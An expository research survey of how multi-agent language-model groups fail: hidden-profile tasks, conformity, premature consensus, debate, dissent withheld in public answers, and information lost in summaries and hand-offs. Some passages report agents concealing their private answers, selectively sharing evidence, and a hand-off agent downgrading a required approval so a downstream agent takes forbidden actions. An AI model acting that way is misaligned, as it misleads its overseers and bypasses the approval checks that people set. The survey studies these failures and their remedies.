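Reasoning made messages more persuasive whether they were right or wrong. The net effect was not clearly different from zero on any of the four tests. When both agents started out wrong, a message with full reasoning led to the right answer less than 2% of the time.

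Li and colleagues also told recipients to check each claim in the message against the problem, then check their own reasoning, before deciding. With this instruction, the share of agents with a right answer that kept it rose from 42.2% to 67.2% on MedQA, but the share of agents with a wrong answer that accepted a correction fell from 80.2% to 56.9%. The instruction made recipients harder to persuade, but not clearly better at telling good arguments from bad ones.

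## Facts that agents hold but do not share

Chu and Shen's agents picked facts from a numbered list, and each task made clear what kind of fact mattered. In an ordinary discussion, an agent has to guess which of the facts it knows are new to the others. Psychologists studied how people handle this problem long before anyone tested language models on it.

### Hidden profiles in human groups

Suppose three people have to choose between options A and B. Seven points favour A and four favour B, all equally convincing. All three know the four points for B and one of the points for A. Each also knows two more points for A that the others don't. So each person sees four points for B and three for A, and prefers B, although the group as a whole has more reasons to choose A.

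Psychologists call this a hidden profile. The facts everyone has favour a worse option, and the facts held by single members reveal the better one. The example comes from *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985), which predicted that discussion would often fail to correct the mistake. A fact that three people know has three chances of coming up, and people tend to mention facts that support what they already prefer.

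If each of three people mentions each point they know with probability 0.4, a point that all three know comes up with probability $1 - 0.6^3$, or 78%, compared with 40% for a point that only one person knows. To switch from B to A, a person has to hear at least two of the four points for A that only the others know. The chance of that is 52%, but it drops to 18% if people's preference for B makes them half as likely to mention points for A.

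In the experiment, groups of four students chose the best of three candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight positive attributes, and the other two had four each. Groups whose members had all read the full descriptions chose A 83% of the time. In another condition, each student read only two of A's good points but all four of B's. When each student had only part of the information, groups tended to choose whichever candidate most members had preferred at the start. The students' recall afterwards indicated that discussion had preserved their distorted picture of the candidates.

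Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about shared facts, which every member knew beforehand, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

Human groups fail to pool facts partly because members misremember them. In an experiment with financial incentives, *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* traced most failures to mistakes in recalling facts. Other members can correct a mistake about a fact that everybody has read, but not about one that only one person has read. This explanation doesn't apply to language-model agents, because their facts stay in their input throughout the discussion.

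### Choosing an evacuation route

Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, adapted the experiment for agents. In one of their tasks, four village leaders have to decide where to evacuate. All four know seven facts, and each also has one fact of its own:

| Destination | What everyone knows | What only one agent knows |
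|---|---|---|
| West City | A bridge leads there. Its hotels are ready and have supplies. | Agent 1: the river is just below the bridge. Agent 2: a dam upstream will release water in a minute. |
| East Town | A tunnel leads there. It offers shelter and volunteers. | Agent 3: the supply truck was heading to the tunnel. Agent 4: a massive fire is blocking the supply truck. |
| North Hill | A driveway and walking trails lead there. Its school is usable but lacks privacy. A mudslide is blocking the trails. | Nothing |

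From the shared facts, North Hill looks like the worst choice. The private facts rule out the other two, but it takes a pair of facts to rule out each one. A river just below the bridge is no danger until the dam releases its water, and the fire matters only to someone who knows that the truck was near the tunnel. That leaves North Hill, which people can still reach by the driveway. The private facts are complements, like the connector types in Chu and Shen's task, so an agent can't tell how important its own fact is without knowing the others.

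The agents aren't told that the others have different information. Each agent votes, discusses the choice with the others in messages of one or two sentences, and votes again. The score is the share of agents that choose correctly. Li and colleagues compare it with a full-information baseline, the score of an agent that has all the facts and votes without discussion.

GPT-4.1 agents and 24 groups of four people first worked on three tasks. The human groups had 15 minutes to chat, and each person earned a dollar for a correct answer and another dollar if the whole group got it right.

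| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 agents | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

GPT-4.1 was better than people at solving the tasks when given all the facts, but worse at solving them through discussion. Discussion closed 54% of the gap between the first and last columns for people and 31% for the agents. The limit on message length probably doesn't explain this, because the discussion lasted 15 rounds and each agent had only one private fact to report.

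### Sixty-five tasks and 15 models

Li and colleagues built a larger test, HiddenBench, by having GPT-4.1 write 200 more tasks and trying each one on GPT-4.1 agents. They kept a task if agents with all the facts were right at least 80% of the time, and agents with only their own share were right at most 20% of the time before any discussion. Fifty-seven tasks passed. The three handmade tasks and five adapted from experiments on people brought the total to 65.

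This filter removes tasks that are too hard for one agent or that don't require pooling information. However, a single model both generated most of the benchmark's tasks and filtered them, so they may be more alike than their varied settings suggest.

Across 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, agents averaged 30.1% accuracy after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents given all the facts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 67.1%. Before discussion, every model scored between 8.2% and 21.7%, worse than guessing among three options, because the shared facts point to a wrong one.

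Neither a model's size nor its score with full information reliably predicted how well it did in a group. Later runs in *Consilience* show the same thing. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 87.7% with all the facts but only 19.5% after discussion, while Llama-3.1-8B scored 61.0% with all the facts and 35.4% after discussion.

### Telling and asking

To find out where the discussions went wrong, Li and colleagues changed one thing at a time, using GPT-4.1 on three tasks:

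| Change to the discussion | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 23.3% |
| A secretary agent summarizes what has been said in every round | 10.0% |
| The prompt says that agents have different information | 36.7% |
| The prompt says to share all information | 46.7% |
| One of the four agents has instructions to dissent | 49.2% |
| Every agent states all its facts in the first round | 96.7% |

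In the last row, nearly every agent chose correctly once all the facts were in the transcript, so the agents could combine them. The main problem here can't be that agents go along with a majority despite hearing good evidence against it, although they sometimes do. The secretary didn't help because a summary can't include a fact that nobody has mentioned. In Chu and Shen's terms, the agents failed at selection rather than utilisation.

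The score of 96.7% is also well above the 73.3% scored by agents that had all the facts from the start. Those agents voted without talking, so their score is not an upper limit on what a group can achieve.

Li and colleagues conclude that agents don't consider what others might know but haven't said, and so don't ask. Their transcripts fit this conclusion. Gemini 2.5 Pro pointed out when something was new to it ("Your point about the dam is new to me") and asked for missing facts, while weaker models settled quickly on a popular answer ("I agree—let's choose East Town"). But the experiments show more directly that agents don't share what they know. Even when instructed to share everything, agents were right only 46.7% of the time, half as often as when the procedure forced them to share everything. No condition in the table adds only an instruction to ask questions, so it remains unclear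 how much asking would help by itself.

Adding a dissenting agent helps partly because the obvious answer in a hidden profile is always wrong, which favors an agent that distrusts obvious answers. When all four agents were told to dissent, 34.2% were right before the discussion began, compared with 0.8% normally, and discussion added only 3.3 percentage points. With a single dissenter, most of the improvement came during the discussion. Two or three dissenters helped less than one. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, human groups that used a devil's advocate also made better decisions than groups in free discussion, though with more emotional conflict.

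Longer discussions didn't reliably improve GPT-4.1's score, which rose from 10.8% after five rounds to 23.3% after 15, then fell to 13.3% after 20. Li and colleagues suggest that long discussions reinforce a wrong consensus, but there were only three tasks, so the fall could be due to chance.

Larger groups generally did worse: groups of three scored 51.4%, groups of four 32.1% and groups of seven only 2.3%. Some decline is inevitable, because each extra agent brings another fact that the group needs. If every fact were necessary and had the same independent chance of coming up, the score for groups of three would imply a chance of about 80% per fact, and groups of seven would succeed 21% of the time. Their actual score was far lower, although Li and colleagues tested only five tasks of that size, and groups of six did better than groups of five.

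### Models released in 2026

The gap was still wide for two models that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2026. *Consilience* tested them on HiddenBench with agents that spoke in a fixed order:

| Model | After discussion | With all the facts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38.4% | 90.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 43.1% | 95.4% |

Both gaps are 52.3 percentage points, slightly more than the average of 50.6 in the original study. These figures are based on each group's plurality vote rather than individual agents' answers, but the individual scores are similar. The newer models are better at solving the tasks when given all the facts, but they still fail to bring those facts out in discussion.

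Results for other recent models are mixed. On a hidden-profile task in *CollabSim* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 agents voted correctly 100% of the time, Qwen3.6 agents 66.7% of the time, and Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Llama 4 agents never. The GPT-5.5 agents also mentioned key facts most often. All the scores are multiples of a third, so each is probably based on only a few votes. The results show that some recent models can solve a hidden-profile task by talking, but not how often they do.

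Chen and colleagues also gave agents guidance from theories of collaboration, such as keeping track of what teammates know. The guidance didn't improve any model's score in the ordinary discussion, and Qwen3.6's score fell from 66.7% to zero. When messages were restricted, GPT-5.5's score fell from 100% to zero with the guidance. The agents sometimes treated the guidance as advice to be polite and agreed early instead of drawing out one another's evidence.

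None of these tests includes the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

### Controlling who speaks and when to stop

Since forced disclosure works so well, a developer could require it. Li and colleagues designed a protocol like this, Exchange-then-Decide, which separates sharing facts from choosing an answer. It raised GPT-4.1's score from 3.7% to 80.0%. The starting score varies a lot between sets of tasks, since the same model scored 23.3% on the three verification tasks.

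*Consilience* instead steers the discussion as it happens:

1. After each message, every agent reports how likely it thinks each answer is.
2. Software measures how uncertain and divided the agents are, how long the discussion has become, and whether the last message added evidence or repeated old points.
3. A controller chooses what should happen next. It can challenge the leading answer, have a dissenter explain its view, ask for a new fact, or bring in an agent that has said little. Some versions can also end the discussion and call a vote.
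4. The software picks the speaker. For a challenge or an explanation, it picks the agent whose beliefs differ most from the group's. Otherwise it picks the one that has spoken least.

It also looks for agreement that comes too soon. Let $p^*$ be the average probability the agents give to the leading answer, and $G$ the amount of new evidence in the last message, from 0 to 1. Early in a discussion, if $p^*$ is above 0.70 and $G$ is below 0.30, the premature-consensus score is

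$$P = p^*(1-G).$$

Suppose the village leaders are 90% sure of East Town after a message that adds little beyond "I agree" and scores $G = 0.1$ for new evidence. Then $P = 0.81$, and the rule-based version of the controller won't allow a vote. If the last message had revealed the fire and scored $G = 0.8$, $P$ would be zero. The rules also require a minimum number of rounds, a clear favourite and little disagreement before a vote.

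These are the average shares of correct group decisions on HiddenBench for 15 models:

| Procedure | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Vote without discussion | 8.3% |
| Discussion in a fixed order | 28.5% |
| All the facts, no discussion | 73.1% |
| Controller that follows fixed rules | 84.3% |
| Language model as controller | 81.6% |
| Language model that can also end the discussion | 81.5% |

The improvement over ordinary discussion is very large, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached 100% with the rule-based controller. But the choice of interventions may not account for all of the improvement. *Consilience* labels each agent's private facts as "visible only to you" and tells agents to share relevant evidence, while HiddenBench's prompts do neither. If the fixed-order discussions used HiddenBench's prompts, the labels alone may explain part of the difference.

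The tasks also suit this method. Most HiddenBench groups have four agents with one private fact each, so asking each agent once for something new could bring out every private fact. An agent that has read a long order history or a whole code library has thousands of private facts, and it can't work out which one to choose from the instruction "share one new fact" alone. *SILO-BENCH*, by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, uses a different kind of pooling problem, with algorithmic tasks in which each agent sees only a fragment of the information.

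The paper's main theoretical contribution is a further check on the controller. The software tries every available intervention from the same point in the discussion and overrules the controller if its choice is too far behind the best one. The check's statistical guarantee covers the software's own score for the discussion, not whether the answer is right. The check also requires the agents to produce messages and update their beliefs for interventions that the system then discards. For the 12 models tested both ways, this extra computation raised the rule-based controller's average accuracy only from about 82% to 83%.

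Drawing in quiet agents seems to matter more. Without that intervention, the controller that could call a vote solved nine fewer of the 65 tasks, a drop of 13.8 percentage points, while the rule-based controller solved only three fewer.

Whether a system should be allowed to stop early depends on how it decides when to stop. On average, the language-model controller did equally well with and without the power to call a vote. In a separate test with Qwen3-8B, the software picked at random from the interventions that had passed the statistical check. The version that could call a vote stopped after an average of 5.4 rounds and succeeded 63.0% of the time, while the version that couldn't went on for an average of 9.5 rounds and succeeded 82.75% of the time. A vote could pass the check before the group had heard all the evidence.

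### Why MAST recorded so few omissions

Withheld information accounts for only 0.8% of the failures in MAST, Cemri and colleagues' study of recorded runs, but it seems to cause most of the wrong answers on HiddenBench. This is probably mainly because agents in MAST's frameworks seldom held facts that the others lacked. In many of the MAST traces, agents discuss mathematics or multiple-choice questions, which normally contain everything they need, and MetaGPT puts its documents in a shared pool. An agent in such systems gains private information mainly by discovering it during the run, as the phone agent did when it read how to log in. HiddenBench, by contrast, gives every agent a private fact in every run and makes those facts necessary for the right answer.

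The two studies also count different things. MAST's figure is a share of all failures, including repeated steps and runs that don't stop, which HiddenBench's short discussions largely rule out. If Li and colleagues are right that agents fail to ask, MAST would count some of the same failures as "no request for clarification", which makes up another 6.8% of its total.

MAST also misses some omissions, because a log seldom shows what information an agent had but didn't share. Annotators could recognize the phone agent's omission because the log showed it reading the documentation. They probably counted other omissions as broken requirements or incorrect checks.

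This undercounting is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Broken task requirements and incorrect checks together make up 20.9% of MAST's failures. Even if a quarter of them began with an omission, withheld information would account for only about 6% of the total. MAST's low figure is therefore reasonable for agents that have access to mostly the same information, but it would be a poor guide to systems that give each agent its own context window, such as Anthropic's research tool or Cursor's planners and workers. Researchers could measure how many omissions go unnoticed by having annotators label HiddenBench discussions without seeing the private facts, then comparing the labels with what each agent knew.

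## Discussions that end in agreement on a wrong answer

On HiddenBench, groups mostly fail because the agents never mention the deciding facts. But a group can end up with a wrong answer even though one member gave the right one at the start and the others read it.

### How a group loses a right answer

Suppose three agents review the bank program, and all three have the client's remark that 03/04 means 3 April. The right verdict can disappear in five steps:

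1. First answers: one agent notices that the program counts 3 April under March, and rejects it. The other two miss this and approve.
2. Exposure: each agent reads the others' verdicts and reasons.
3. Revision: the agent that found the bug sees two approvals, decides that it must have misread something, and approves too.
4. Early agreement: all three now agree. If the software stops at consensus, the review ends here.
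5. Ignored corrections: if the discussion goes on and a test gives a March total that is too high, the agents look for some other cause, because they have already settled that the dates are fine.

*Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026) describes a real case of the third step. An agent that had correctly found a bug in a piece of code withdrew its objection, citing the vote and nothing in the code: "The majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation."

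The same steps can correct a dissenter when the majority is right. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) found that language models' answers follow their peers' more closely than people's do, which helps or harms the group depending on whether the majority has the better answer.

### Agents that give up right answers

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, ran Du and colleagues' debate procedure with ten different groups of three agents. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, all small, with Mistral much the weakest. The table compares a majority vote on the first answers with a vote after two rounds of debate, for five of the groups:

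| Group | CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| Three Llama | 63.0% → 58.6% | 61.6% → 57.8% | 87.6% → 84.2% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Llama | 66.2% → 64.4% | 65.0% → 68.0% | 88.4% → 92.8% |
| One of each | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |

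Debate lowered the score in 21 of the 30 comparisons across all ten groups, including every one on CommonsenseQA, though many of the changes were small enough to be due to chance. More agents switched from a right answer to a wrong one than the other way round, partly because a group that starts out mostly right has more right answers that can change. An agent was most likely to give up a right answer when no other agent in the group shared it.

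Wynn and colleagues tried promising the agents a payoff for every correct answer. This didn't reduce the harmful switches, and in many cases there were more of them. That isn't very surprising, because an agent that thinks the majority is probably right will follow it to be right.

Mixing models is another common proposal, but the evidence for it is uneven. In the table, debate helped two Llama agents on MMLU and GSM8K when the third agent was the stronger GPT-4o-mini, and hurt them when it was Mistral. In *The Cost of Consensus*, a mixed team of small Llama and Ministral models lost 14.0 percentage points on hard MMLU questions by debating. The team lost 10.8 points when each agent only reviewed its own work, so most of the loss may come from revising answers at all. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) found that mixed groups of small models only occasionally beat the best group built on one model. However,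 *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) reports that mixing agents makes a group less likely to entrench a bias that its members share.

In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), an "advocate" agent and a "domain expert" agent running on the same model made nearly the same mistakes (correlation 0.86). A "skeptic" agent's mistakes were more independent, but only on two of the harder question sets.

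### Unanimous after one exchange

Shu measured how quickly disagreement disappears. Seven models, each from a different provider, judged whether pieces of code were correct. They judged first alone and then in three rounds, in which each model read the other six models' verdicts and short extracts of their reasons. The correct answers came from running each program's full set of tests.

The judges were unanimous on 39.5% of 291 programs before the discussion and on 95.2% after one round. The majority verdict's accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%. Unanimous wrong verdicts rose from 8 to 22 by the third round. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) likewise found that the most consistent effect of debate on a group was stronger agreement on errors.

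To find out whether the judges had persuaded one another, Shu repeated the first round with less information, using 280 of the programs:

| What the judges saw before their second verdict | Unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|
| (First verdict, for comparison) | 43.2% |
| Nothing new, only a request to look again | 83.6% |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78.2% |
| The other judges' real verdicts, no reasons | 89.6% |
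| The other judges' real verdicts and reasons | 93.9% |

Most of the agreement would have formed without discussion, because different models tend to settle on the same answer when they take a second look. Other judges' verdicts mainly affected the direction of the changes. When the verdicts were random, 89.5% of the changes still went towards the random majority. Real reasons added only 4.3 percentage points, although the extracts stopped at 400 characters, which leaves little room for an argument.

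Shu recommends checking the panel's answers before the judges take a second look or see one another's verdicts. In one experiment, one judge's vote was replaced with the result of running a fifth of each program's tests. This corrected the majority on two of the 291 programs when done before the discussion. It corrected none when done afterwards, because a single vote can change the outcome only when the panel is split four to three, and almost no such splits remained.

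Two programs is a small gain. A split first vote is also only a weak sign of error. Of the panel's 24 initial errors, 16 came with a split vote, but so did most of its correct verdicts. The majority was wrong on about 9% of split votes and 7% of unanimous ones. A close vote is a stronger sign. Across the full set of 600 programs, which includes many harder ones, the majority was wrong on 35% of four-to-three votes and 15% of the rest. A developer can save the agents' first answers without extra model calls and check the closest votes first.

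### Failed and successful debates compared

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied how failed debates differ from successful ones in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. They collected 3,211 multi-round runs that ended in a wrong answer, on subjects including medicine, finance, ethics and programming. The groups usually had three, five or seven agents, all running on open-weight models.

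A language model labelled the errors in each run under six headings: reasoning, communication, consensus, recovery, coordination, and use of tools or evidence. Two narrower labels describe the end of the process above. Premature consensus means agents agree without independently checking the answer. Persistent wrong framing means they keep misreading the problem after a correction or a better reading has appeared.

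The team then labelled 500 successful debates and compared them with the failed ones on the same six sets of non-programming tasks. The figures are shares of runs:

| Error | Successful runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Use of tools or evidence | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Premature consensus | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Persistent wrong framing | 0.08 | 0.60 |

Pitre and colleagues conclude that agents in successful debates make just as many reasoning mistakes but recover from them. The table supports this less firmly than it appears to. They asked the labeller why each failed debate had failed, but for successful debates they asked for any errors and concealed the outcome. A labeller that has been told a group was wrong will more readily call its agreement premature. The study's shares for all 3,211 failed runs (59.6% for premature consensus and 62.1% for wrong framing) also come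 from the failure-focused labelling, and they include programming, so they aren't comparable with the figures for successful runs. In addition, a group that finishes with a wrong answer has almost by definition kept to a wrong framing.

A smaller test in the same study avoids the labelling problem. For each of 152 questions, the researchers took one debate that reached the right answer and one that reached a wrong answer, and had a model label both without showing it which was which. Premature consensus appeared in 134 of the 304 debates, almost equally often in the right and wrong ones. On questions that could go either way, then, it didn't make a wrong answer noticeably more likely.

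The study's comparisons of system designs are more reliable, because they use the same questions and change one thing at a time. Letting agents retrieve relevant passages cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two tests that require linking several facts. Increasing the number of agents from three to seven did not significantly reduce failures, and neither did assigning roles or adding a supervisor, although supervised groups switched answers less often.

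Discussion in these runs did more good than harm overall. It corrected a wrong initial majority in 20.7% of runs and overturned a correct one in 3.6%. On ethics questions it did more harm than good, correcting a wrong majority in 3.3% of runs and overturning a correct one in 12.3%. The overall results are better than in the experiments by Wynn and colleagues, possibly because many of these agents had documents or tools to consult.

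They recommend, among other things, evidence checks before a group closes a discussion. They didn't test such checks directly, so the retrieval result is the closest evidence that the checks would help. Asking agents how sure they are would be a poor substitute, because stated confidence rose more in debates that ended wrong (by 10.5 points, to 89 out of 100) than in those that ended right (by 5.5 points, to 93).

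Pitre and colleagues also built an early-warning monitor that tracks how the agents' answers and confidence change from round to round, but not what they write. It flagged 69% of cases of premature consensus before they began, and 60% of its warnings were correct. Overall, it classified 66% of debates correctly, compared with 56% for a monitor that never gives a warning. It did much better at predicting that a group would not recover after an agent had answered "unknown" (89% against 69%), but warning whenever an agent abstains worked nearly as well. The researchers did not test whether acting on the warnings improves answers. Premature consensus was about as common in debates that ended with the right answer as in those that ended with a wrong one, so acting on the warnings would interrupt many groups that were doing fine.

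### When the minority is right

Pitre and colleagues found that groups of three agents overrode an initially correct minority and ended with a wrong answer in 11.4% of runs, compared with 17.7% for groups of seven. Some increase is expected, because a larger group is more likely to include an agent that starts with the right answer.

He, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Minority Sentinel*, tested ways to recover correct answers that most agents in a debate reject. Three small models from different companies debated 1,754 questions for two rounds. They ended split two to one on 686 questions, and the lone model was right on 175 of those, about a quarter.

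| Rule for two-to-one splits | Helpful reversals | Harmful reversals | Change in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the minority's answer | 175 | 511 | −19.2 points |
| GPT-4o reads the debate and decides | 70 | 94 | −1.4 points |
| Trained classifier | 39 | 9 | +1.7 points |

The classifier is a small statistical model that uses signs such as how often each side endorsed the other's reasoning and whether the minority brought new arguments. It overturns the majority only when its confidence is fairly high. He and colleagues set that confidence threshold separately for each test, using the same questions on which they scored the classifier, so the gain on new questions would probably be smaller. The classifier also has to be trained on past debates with known answers.

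In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people went along with an obviously wrong majority about 32% of the time, but only 5.5% of the time when one other person dissented. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) repeated this with 12 language models and found no such drop on average. The models conformed 13.3% of the time without another dissenter and 14.1% with one, though the larger models did conform slightly less when they had one. All the frontier models in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) also conformed, mainly when the group's answer was close to their own. A slightly wrong answer may therefore spread more easily among agents than an absurd one.

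### Compromising with an expert

A group can also lose a right answer by averaging it with worse ones. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, had four agents rank 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the moon. One agent had the reasoning behind NASA's ranking. When the others didn't know who the expert was, the team's error was 78.7% larger than the expert's. It was still 81.8% larger when the prompt named the expert and urged the others to defer, so finding the expert was clearly not the main difficulty.

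In one discussion, the expert refused to move a heating unit up the list, because the crew would be on the sunlit side of the moon and their spacesuits controlled the temperature. Another agent called these points valid but proposed eighth place as a compromise. Errors on this task were larger in teams that compromised more and smaller in teams that deferred more to the expert. Earlier studies found that human teams usually perform as well as their expert once they know who it is. Compromising did have an advantage, since an agent instructed to sabotage the ranking did little damage.

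Those teams used small models. The researchers also gave harder questions to mixed teams drawn from a range of models that included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5:

| Test | Best single model | Team | Team told whom to trust on each question | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 86.5% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 78.0% | 76.0% | 83.0% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 52.0% | 51.0% | 60.0% | 62.3% |
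| Humanity's Last Exam | 29.0% | 28.0% | 36.0% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 73.5% | 63.0% | 75.0% | 79.0% |

The paper's headline loss of up to 41.1% compares the team with the last column, a score that a team could reach only by knowing which model was right each time. Compared with the best single model, the teams lost two points or less on four of the five tests and 10.5 points on MATH-500. When the researchers named an expert for each question, the teams beat the best single model on four tests. But the researchers picked the experts using the models' results on those same questions, which a developer wouldn't have.

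### Private and public answers

An agent that joins the majority may have changed its answer, or it may only have stopped stating its original one. To distinguish these cases, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, called the model twice in each round with the same information. One call asked for an answer to publish to the group, and the other for a private answer that no one would see. A difference between the two answers shows that the audience matters, though the private answer doesn't prove what the model "believes". *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) reports that four of six models conformed more when votes were public.

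Mansuri and colleagues use a simple model to work out when a few correct agents can win over a group that is almost entirely wrong. It has three quantities:

- $c$ is the chance that an agent that disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway.
- $a$ is the chance that an agent that does this also adopts that answer privately.
- $\gamma$ is the net pull towards the truth when agents state their disagreement: the rate at which disagreement turns wrong agents right, minus the rate at which it turns right agents wrong.

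In each round, the number of correct agents is multiplied by

$$\Lambda = 1 - ca + (1-c)\gamma.$$

The term $ca$ counts correct agents that keep quiet and then change their minds, and $(1-c)\gamma$ counts those gained because somebody spoke up. The correct minority grows if $\Lambda$ is above 1, which means that $c$ must be below

$$c^* = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma + a}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.6$ and $a = 0.5$, the threshold is about 55%. The correct minority grows by 27% a round if agents withhold their dissent 30% of the time, and shrinks by 17% a round if they withhold it 70% of the time. If disagreement pulls agents no more towards right answers than wrong ones, as in Choi and colleagues' urn model, $\gamma$ and the threshold are both zero.

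The main test was a hiring decision with a hidden profile. Five agents chose between two candidates over three rounds, and each agent could reveal one private finding per round. Across nine models, the further a group's withholding rate was above its threshold, the less discussion helped. The pattern also held on HiddenBench and a medical test, but not clearly on a set of multi-step factual questions.

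The easiest remedy is to tell agents to give their honest answer even if it contradicts everyone else, which reduced withholding and made discussion more useful. Telling them that the team valued agreement had the opposite effect.

In a further experiment with four models, the software controlled what agents said in public. When it replaced their public answers with the majority's, the benefit of discussion nearly vanished. When it published their private answers instead, only GPT-4o-mini improved. The other three, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, already gave the same answer in private and in public, so there was little hidden dissent to reveal. Collecting private answers during a discussion may do little for newer models. Collecting answers before agents see anyone else's may still help, because the majority hasn't yet influenced them.

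Models that reason before answering privately adopted the majority's answer more often, and tended to reveal evidence for their own choice while withholding evidence against it. The researchers tested six models at two reasoning settings, and discussion helped all six more when reasoning was off or, for Gemini, at its lowest setting. However, the hiring task fixes in advance how many agents can start with the right answer. On ordinary problems, turning reasoning off would probably make the agents' first answers worse.

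Some of what the study counts as withholding is also sensible. An agent that changes its answer after reading new evidence counts as having withheld its earlier view, and in the reasoning models the shared evidence usually did favour the majority. Groups that started out wrong also recovered more often than the equations predict. They recovered when agents shared their private clues, which the equations don't account for.

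## Information lost or altered as it passes between agents

In a debate, agents usually read one another's answers directly. In a chain or a hierarchy, a fact may have to pass through several agents before it reaches the one that needs it, and each can shorten, reword or omit it. MAST's failure modes include withholding information and losing conversation history, but they don't cover a requirement that is weakened as agents pass it on.

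### Summaries of summaries

In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) used 56 small text games with hidden rules to measure what information is lost through a chain of summaries. An agent that knows nothing about a game almost never wins it, while an agent that has read the rules, which fit in 300 characters, nearly always wins. Eight agents played one life each in sequence, and each left a 300-character note for the next. For comparison, a single agent played all eight lives and remembered everything.

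All six models learned less in the chain. With four of them, the eighth agent did about as well as the single agent had done on its fourth life. Liu then varied what each agent received. These are scores out of 5 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, on the ten games where its chain lost most:

| What the next agent receives | Average score |
|---|---|
| A note based on the previous note and one life | 1.65 |
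| A note of the same length, based on the record of every life so far | 3.47 |
| The full record | 4.29 |
| (A single agent that played every life) | 4.24 |

Changing the agent did not lower scores. Compressing the record once lowered them by about 0.8 points, and writing each summary from the previous one lowered them by another 1.8, or 70% of the total loss. These results overstate the benefit of writing from the full record, because the games were picked for the summary chain's poor scores, and some of those scores will have been low by chance. Across all 56 games, writing from the full record still recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 points lost.

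Longer notes helped too, but telling the writer to revise the old note or keep a ledger of what it had confirmed made little difference. Liu's explanation is that a note contains only what its writer has worked out. If a rule takes several lives to discover, the early observations look unimportant, so the writer leaves them out and the agent that could have made sense of them never sees them. The planner in the bank example has an easier job because the client stated the date format outright. But a remark that only becomes important later could be left out in the same way, so whoever writes the next summary should have the original record.

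### When the context window fills

Software also has to shorten an agent's history when the context window fills up. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, describes how some agents do this. SWE-agent keeps the first tool result and the most recent ones, and drops those in between. Agentless removes files from the bottom of a ranked list and reduces functions to their headers. Either method can remove information that a later step needs.

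Many other systems ask a model for a summary, a process called compaction. Google's Gemini CLI is the only agent in the study that then checks whether the summary has lost anything critical. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that an agent has to write the summary before it knows the next question, and that each later compaction starts from the previous summary, so it can only discard more information.

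Compaction, in which an agent continues working from a summary of its earlier context, resembles a hand-off from the agent to itself. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested it in single agents. In one test, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules: no copying of the original, no internet access, and an original implementation. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules, and after ten summaries about two were missing.

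For the two models with million-token context windows, more frequent compaction did not measurably change task scores. The agents could check their progress by rereading their files, but the rules existed only in the conversation. In real coding sessions, summaries omitted instructions about how to work or what not to touch about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Testing only the finished program would not reveal these omissions.

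### Weakened requirements, hidden guesses and old copies

Rewording a message can mislead the next agent even when the message still mentions the problem. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a reviewer agent correctly finds that an action lacks a required approval. A second agent then writes the hand-off for a third, which has to act without seeing the policy. In one example, the second agent describes the approval as a formality that shouldn't hold up the deadline, and the third acknowledges that the approval is missing but asks to send the document anyway.

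When the hand-off left the next agent to sort out the approval, it weakened the approval requirement in 76.7% of cases, and 60.8% of cases ended in a forbidden action. These figures don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use, because Sun and colleagues chose how the requirement was reworded, and the third agent's instructions allowed it to act despite a mere caveat.

They also repaired 64 weakened hand-offs by adding back four details: that the action must stop, which approval is missing, who can grant it, and what to do meanwhile. The rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. Telling the third agent to check for authorization instead reduced the rate to 1.6%, but it left the hand-off unchanged, so any later agent would receive the weakened version. Text can also become distorted without any deadline or pressure. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) had models translate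 the same content back and forth, and longer chains distorted it more.

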